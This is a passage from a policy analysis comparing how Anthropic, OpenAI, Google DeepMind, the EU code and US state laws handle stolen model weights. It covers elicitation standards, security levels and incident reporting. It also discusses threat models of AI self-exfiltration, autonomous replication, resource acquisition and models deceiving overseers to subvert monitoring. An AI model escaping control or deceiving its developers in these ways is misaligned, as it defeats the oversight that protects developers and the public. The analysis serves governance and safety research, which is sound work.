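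CBRN-3 covered people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Evaluators had to compare what these people could do with full access to the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023. The evaluators had to assume an attacker with funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. CBRN-4 covered moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. A model would cross it if it could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. These descriptions come close to the written list of resources, R, that an inability claim needs.

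Under Section 3.2, a model counted as below a threshold only if evaluators showed that they could not get sufficiently useful results from it, even with enough resources to "extrapolate to realistic attackers". Anthropic told them to assume that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and weight theft were possible, and therefore to test versions of the model without safety training. They also had to consider what an attacker could gain from agent software, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.

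The finding had to hold unless there were surprising advances in "widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning improvements made to a model after its main training. Anthropic counted a technique as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without extensive custom infrastructure or confidential information. A leading state has both, so although the policy had a threshold for state users, its standard of proof left out some of what a state could do to improve the model.

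Anthropic also left a margin in case a thief took the model in the months after testing and improved it past a threshold, though it admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate. Its first policy, from 2023, had called for a sixfold buffer in *effective compute*, which expresses an improvement in a model as the increase in training computation that would have produced it. Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements were equivalent to tripling effective compute each year. At that rate, a model with a sixfold buffer would take about 20 months to reach the threshold through such enhancements alone (ln 6 / ln 3 ≈ 1.6 years).

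A developer could use a figure like this to estimate how long a finding about a stolen model will stay valid, although a thief with better methods than the industry average would use up the buffer sooner. Anthropic dropped the requirement in 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy updates page that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts.

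Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model needed a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The official in charge of the policy could also order one at any time, including after a theft, but theft did not in itself require one. Anthropic did promise a procedure for responding to security incidents involving weights, and exercises to practise it.

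### States outside the security standard

Anthropic required models that crossed the CBRN-3 threshold to have protection from most criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, along with about ten non-state groups with similar resources. It reasoned that further testing should confirm that the models would not meaningfully increase these excluded attackers' ability to do harm.

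This reasoning works for weapons, where CBRN-4 provided a test for state users, but it is weaker for hacking. Anthropic promised to test its models' hacking abilities but set no threshold for them, so even an alarming result would not automatically have required protection against theft by states. A state could have stolen a model that was well below CBRN-4 but very useful to its hackers.

In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights. It argued that the harm behind CBRN-3 would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to make that happen. This is plausible if the thief keeps the weights private, but an employee who published them would give everyone an unguarded model at once.

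### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect on 8 July, still sets different thresholds for different users. For each of the three thresholds in the table, the developer should make a strong argument that the people listed will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights.

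| What the model can do | People the argument must cover | Recommended protection of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Help make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help make novel chemical or biological weapons | Attackers in general, including well-resourced ones | Roughly SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
| Automate research in fields such as weapons or AI | Any user or team, including those backed by leading states | Roughly SL4, depending on the strongest likely attackers |

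The threshold for novel weapons has changed since the spring. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of the relevant users. Anthropic now defines the threshold by the expertise the model replaces. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Such a team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes.

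This definition is useful when the holder changes because it separates what the model contributes from what the holder has to supply. A small criminal group that stole such a model would have the specialist's knowledge but not the team. An escaped model would also lack the team, and it would need a laboratory too.

SL4 seems low for a model that can automate AI research, because leading states would presumably make stealing it a top priority, and only SL5 is meant to stop such attempts. Anthropic seems aware of this, since its plans include research on unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

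These are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the rewrite, lists what Anthropic promises regardless of its competitors, including maintaining at least its existing ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic designed the security part of those protections mainly to stop non-state thieves. The recommended argument for novel weapons covers a state that targets the company, but the firm commitment on security does not clearly cover one.

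The rewrite also removed the detailed instructions for testing. Version 3.4 no longer requires evaluators to assume theft or to test a model without its safety training, though they may still do both. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will be needed, so it requires arguments instead. To learn which resources a finding assumed, readers have to check the company's *Risk Reports*, published every three to six months.

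Anthropic publishes a risk analysis between its regular reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Theft and self-exfiltration are not listed as triggers. A known theft should still appear in the next regular report, which must cover anything material to the risk analysis, but that report could be up to six months away. By then, a Chinese thief could have used up nearly all of the lead gained by stealing the best American model.

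### OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI has two overlapping sets of rules. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. According to OpenAI (2026), the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

In the newer document, OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. It adds safety margins, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. These precautions also make sense for stolen models, because a thief may get more out of a model than the evaluators did. But the framework does not specify how large a margin would be enough for a thief with a state's resources.

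For weapons, the middle risk tier covers a model that gives novices enough help, beyond the tools available in 2021, to create known threats. The top tier covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the engineering or synthesis itself when connected to equipment. For hacking, the middle tier covers substantial help to small organisations, and the top tier includes a model with tools that can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without human help. A model in this tier would be dangerous with almost any holder. None of the tiers specifies a state as the user, so a result below the top tier doesn't show what a state's specialists could do with the model.

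The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released. In some cases it also applies to models in internal use, when the risk is that they might circumvent oversight. A thief may prefer an unreleased model, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. If somebody stole such a model before OpenAI had assessed how people could misuse it, no finding would carry over to the thief.

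The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly addresses this problem. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. It aims to test for the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract, using a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. The quality of a finding therefore depends on which adversary OpenAI assumed.

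In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, tightened network access and began preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. These reviews happen only when OpenAI decides to move the model, so a thief can use a stolen research model without any review.

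If OpenAI learns of an incident, its governance framework calls for staff to establish the cause, scope and impact, contain the damage, make longer-term repairs and report to the authorities where necessary. The listed steps do not include a new capability test, although OpenAI uses incident investigations in its risk assessments. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. Losing the weights could clearly be one such condition, but the framework does not name it.

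### Google DeepMind's framework

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets *critical capability levels* and recommends a RAND security level for each. It recommends SL2 for the CBRN weapons level, which concerns severe harm by actors with low to medium resources. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that can automate it.

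Major criminal groups and states could still steal a model protected at SL2. A criminal group might fall within the range of resources that the weapons level covers, but a state would not. DeepMind's finding about weapons would therefore have little bearing on states, the thieves best able to take the model.

### The decline of autonomous replication as a threshold

All these company frameworks still cover theft, at least as something to prevent, but autonomous replication has become less prominent. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that reached a threshold for ARA, the abilities a model would need to survive and spread by itself. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which a model reached if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it led only to more tests and faster preparation.

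Anthropic explained that the level of autonomous replication and adaptation it had first considered did not require ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy still described the underlying concern that models might earn money and run copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations". Version 3.4 mentions autonomous replication only in the changelog.

The other two companies have made similar choices. DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. In 2025 the company replaced it with levels for models that might deceive their overseers. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists ARA as a subject for research, without the thresholds it sets for biology, hacking and self-improvement.

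OpenAI's newer framework partly restores it. One example in the top tier for loss of control is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". But the same tier describes a model better than the most expert humans at most complex projects. A model could spread without being nearly that capable, as the 27-billion-parameter model in Palisade's chain did on prepared targets. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

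Anthropic now concentrates on misaligned models that have access to sensitive systems inside AI companies and, later, governments. An escaped copy would lose most of that access, which may be why the company considers escape less urgent than sabotage from inside. Its October 2025 pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 still included self-exfiltration followed by autonomous operation among the ways a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe. But the current policy sets no threshold for how good a model may become at acquiring resources before the company has to act.

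Only part of the reasoning in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) would still apply if a model escaped. Some of its main claims are about the models themselves, such as that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and these would also apply to an unaltered copy elsewhere. The report also claims that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. Its safeguards include monitoring of internal use and sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems, and neither would restrain a copy on somebody else's computers.

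### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, comes closer than the company policies to covering both theft and self-exfiltration.

Developers who sign it agree that, when a risk scenario involves misuse, their elicitation will at least match what the relevant misusers could realistically achieve. They may need to vary the computation allowed per task, the agent software and the tools, or fine-tune the model. A developer whose scenarios include theft by a state would have to at least match what that state could realistically achieve. A developer that left it out could meet the requirement with much less effort.

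The code also requires tests to match the expected context of use, such as the tools that customers will connect to the model. This is of little help with an escaped model, since a computer that the model has broken into is not an expected context of use. But elsewhere the code lists self-replication among the possible sources of loss of control, and its provisions on insider threats expressly include models that try to exfiltrate themselves.

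A developer must send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including "(self-)exfiltration" of the weights. The brackets mean that the same deadline applies whether a person or the model took the weights. The report is due even if nobody has been hurt. The developer must then send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

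A separate rule could lead to a new assessment. Before release, a developer gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been materially undermined. The code's examples include serious incidents and material changes in the model's affordances, such as access to more tools or computation, and a theft could bring about both. Developers also generally have to update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months.

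The code doesn't explicitly require new capability tests after every exfiltration. A developer could update its report by arguing that its earlier tests already covered what the thief could do with the model. That would be reasonable if it had tested the model with resources comparable to the thief's, and the AI Office could ask to see the evidence. The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public, presumably because stealing it would add little danger.

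### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law lets developers decide whose resources their tests should imitate.

SB 53 lists stolen weights and loss of control separately among the *critical safety incidents* that developers must report to the state. One entry covers unauthorised access to, or exfiltration of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, and another covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. A self-exfiltration that hurt someone could fall under both.

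Because both entries require injury, neither would make a developer report that a state had stolen its model and used it quietly for espionage, which may be the theft the developer would most want to know about. A third entry does not require injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. California could therefore learn, before anyone was hurt, that a model had escaped by deceiving its developer.

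Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law does not require them to repeat their capability tests afterwards. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model, but a thief's changes to a stolen copy do not trigger that duty. They also send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. Those summaries could mention an incident but need not include new tests.

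The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 counted the theft or "escape" of model weights as a safety incident if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. That wording would have given officials a better chance of hearing about a theft that caused no immediate harm. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report. Like California's law, it requires a report after an incident but not a new capability assessment.

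The table compares the rules on the points that matter most for a new holder.

| Rules | Whose resources tests should reflect | Theft | Self-exfiltration | Grounds for a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Realistic attackers using widely accessible techniques | Evaluators assume it is possible | A checkpoint for autonomy | Better models, six months of improvements or an official's decision |
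| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Different users at each threshold, with no detailed test rules | Part of the recommended argument | No separate threshold | Regular reports and riskier models |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Novices, small organisations, experts or the model alone | Mainly a matter of security | Resource acquisition is an example in the top tier | Possible at any stage; incidents can inform it |
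| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Low- to medium-resourced actors, for CBRN weapons | A security level for each capability | Indirectly, through misalignment | Mainly progress in the models |
| EU code | Relevant misusers, or the expected use | Report within five days | Report within five days | An undermined justification, or generally six months |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | The developer decides | Report if it causes death or injury | Report after injury, or after certain kinds of deception | New or substantially modified models |

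### Testing once and relying on security

The present approach is defensible when the thieves have modest resources. If evaluators have removed a model's refusals, fine-tuned it and given it good agent software, they have already done much of what a criminal group would do, so a theft by such a group gives them little reason to repeat the assessment. Regular tests of newer models also show how elicitation is improving, and the developer can apply those lessons to an older, stolen model.

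Security measures can then protect against thieves whom the tests don't cover. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed starting its next model's main training from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve the protection of its weights, and may wait longer if progress is unsatisfactory. A developer that prevents a theft doesn't have to guess what the thief could do. After a theft, finding out how it happened and protecting the remaining models may be more urgent than another round of tests.

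But a developer that relies on security has accepted a risk because it assumes theft is unlikely. Suppose it estimates a 2% chance that a state will steal its model, and a 10% chance that the state would then cause a catastrophe with it. The combined risk is 0.2%. When the developer learns of the theft, the risk rises fiftyfold, to 10%, although the model and its test results haven't changed. The developer also probably studied the 10% estimate less carefully, because it mattered little while theft seemed unlikely. Any argument that multiplies the two chances has the same weakness.

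Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. This fairly describes a model that its developer still controls. The danger from a stolen copy depends instead on what the model can do and what the thief adds.

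The rules are weakest for an escaped model. Most of the company frameworks specify the skills or resources of at least some human users, but none specifies how much money or computing power a model might acquire by itself, or over what period. A company could therefore follow its own policy carefully and still not know what an escaped model could do after six months on rented servers. Security also protects less completely against escape than against theft, because a model may already have legitimate access to systems that an outside thief would have to break into.

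Most triggers for a new assessment depend on something the developer does, such as training a better model, modifying an old one or releasing it. The main exceptions are fixed intervals, Anthropic's former provision for an official's decision, and the EU code's rule about undermined justifications. A developer could make the EU rule much more useful by stating before release that its justification assumes the developer still controls the weights. After a theft or an escape, the developer would then find it hard to argue that the justification still held without further work.
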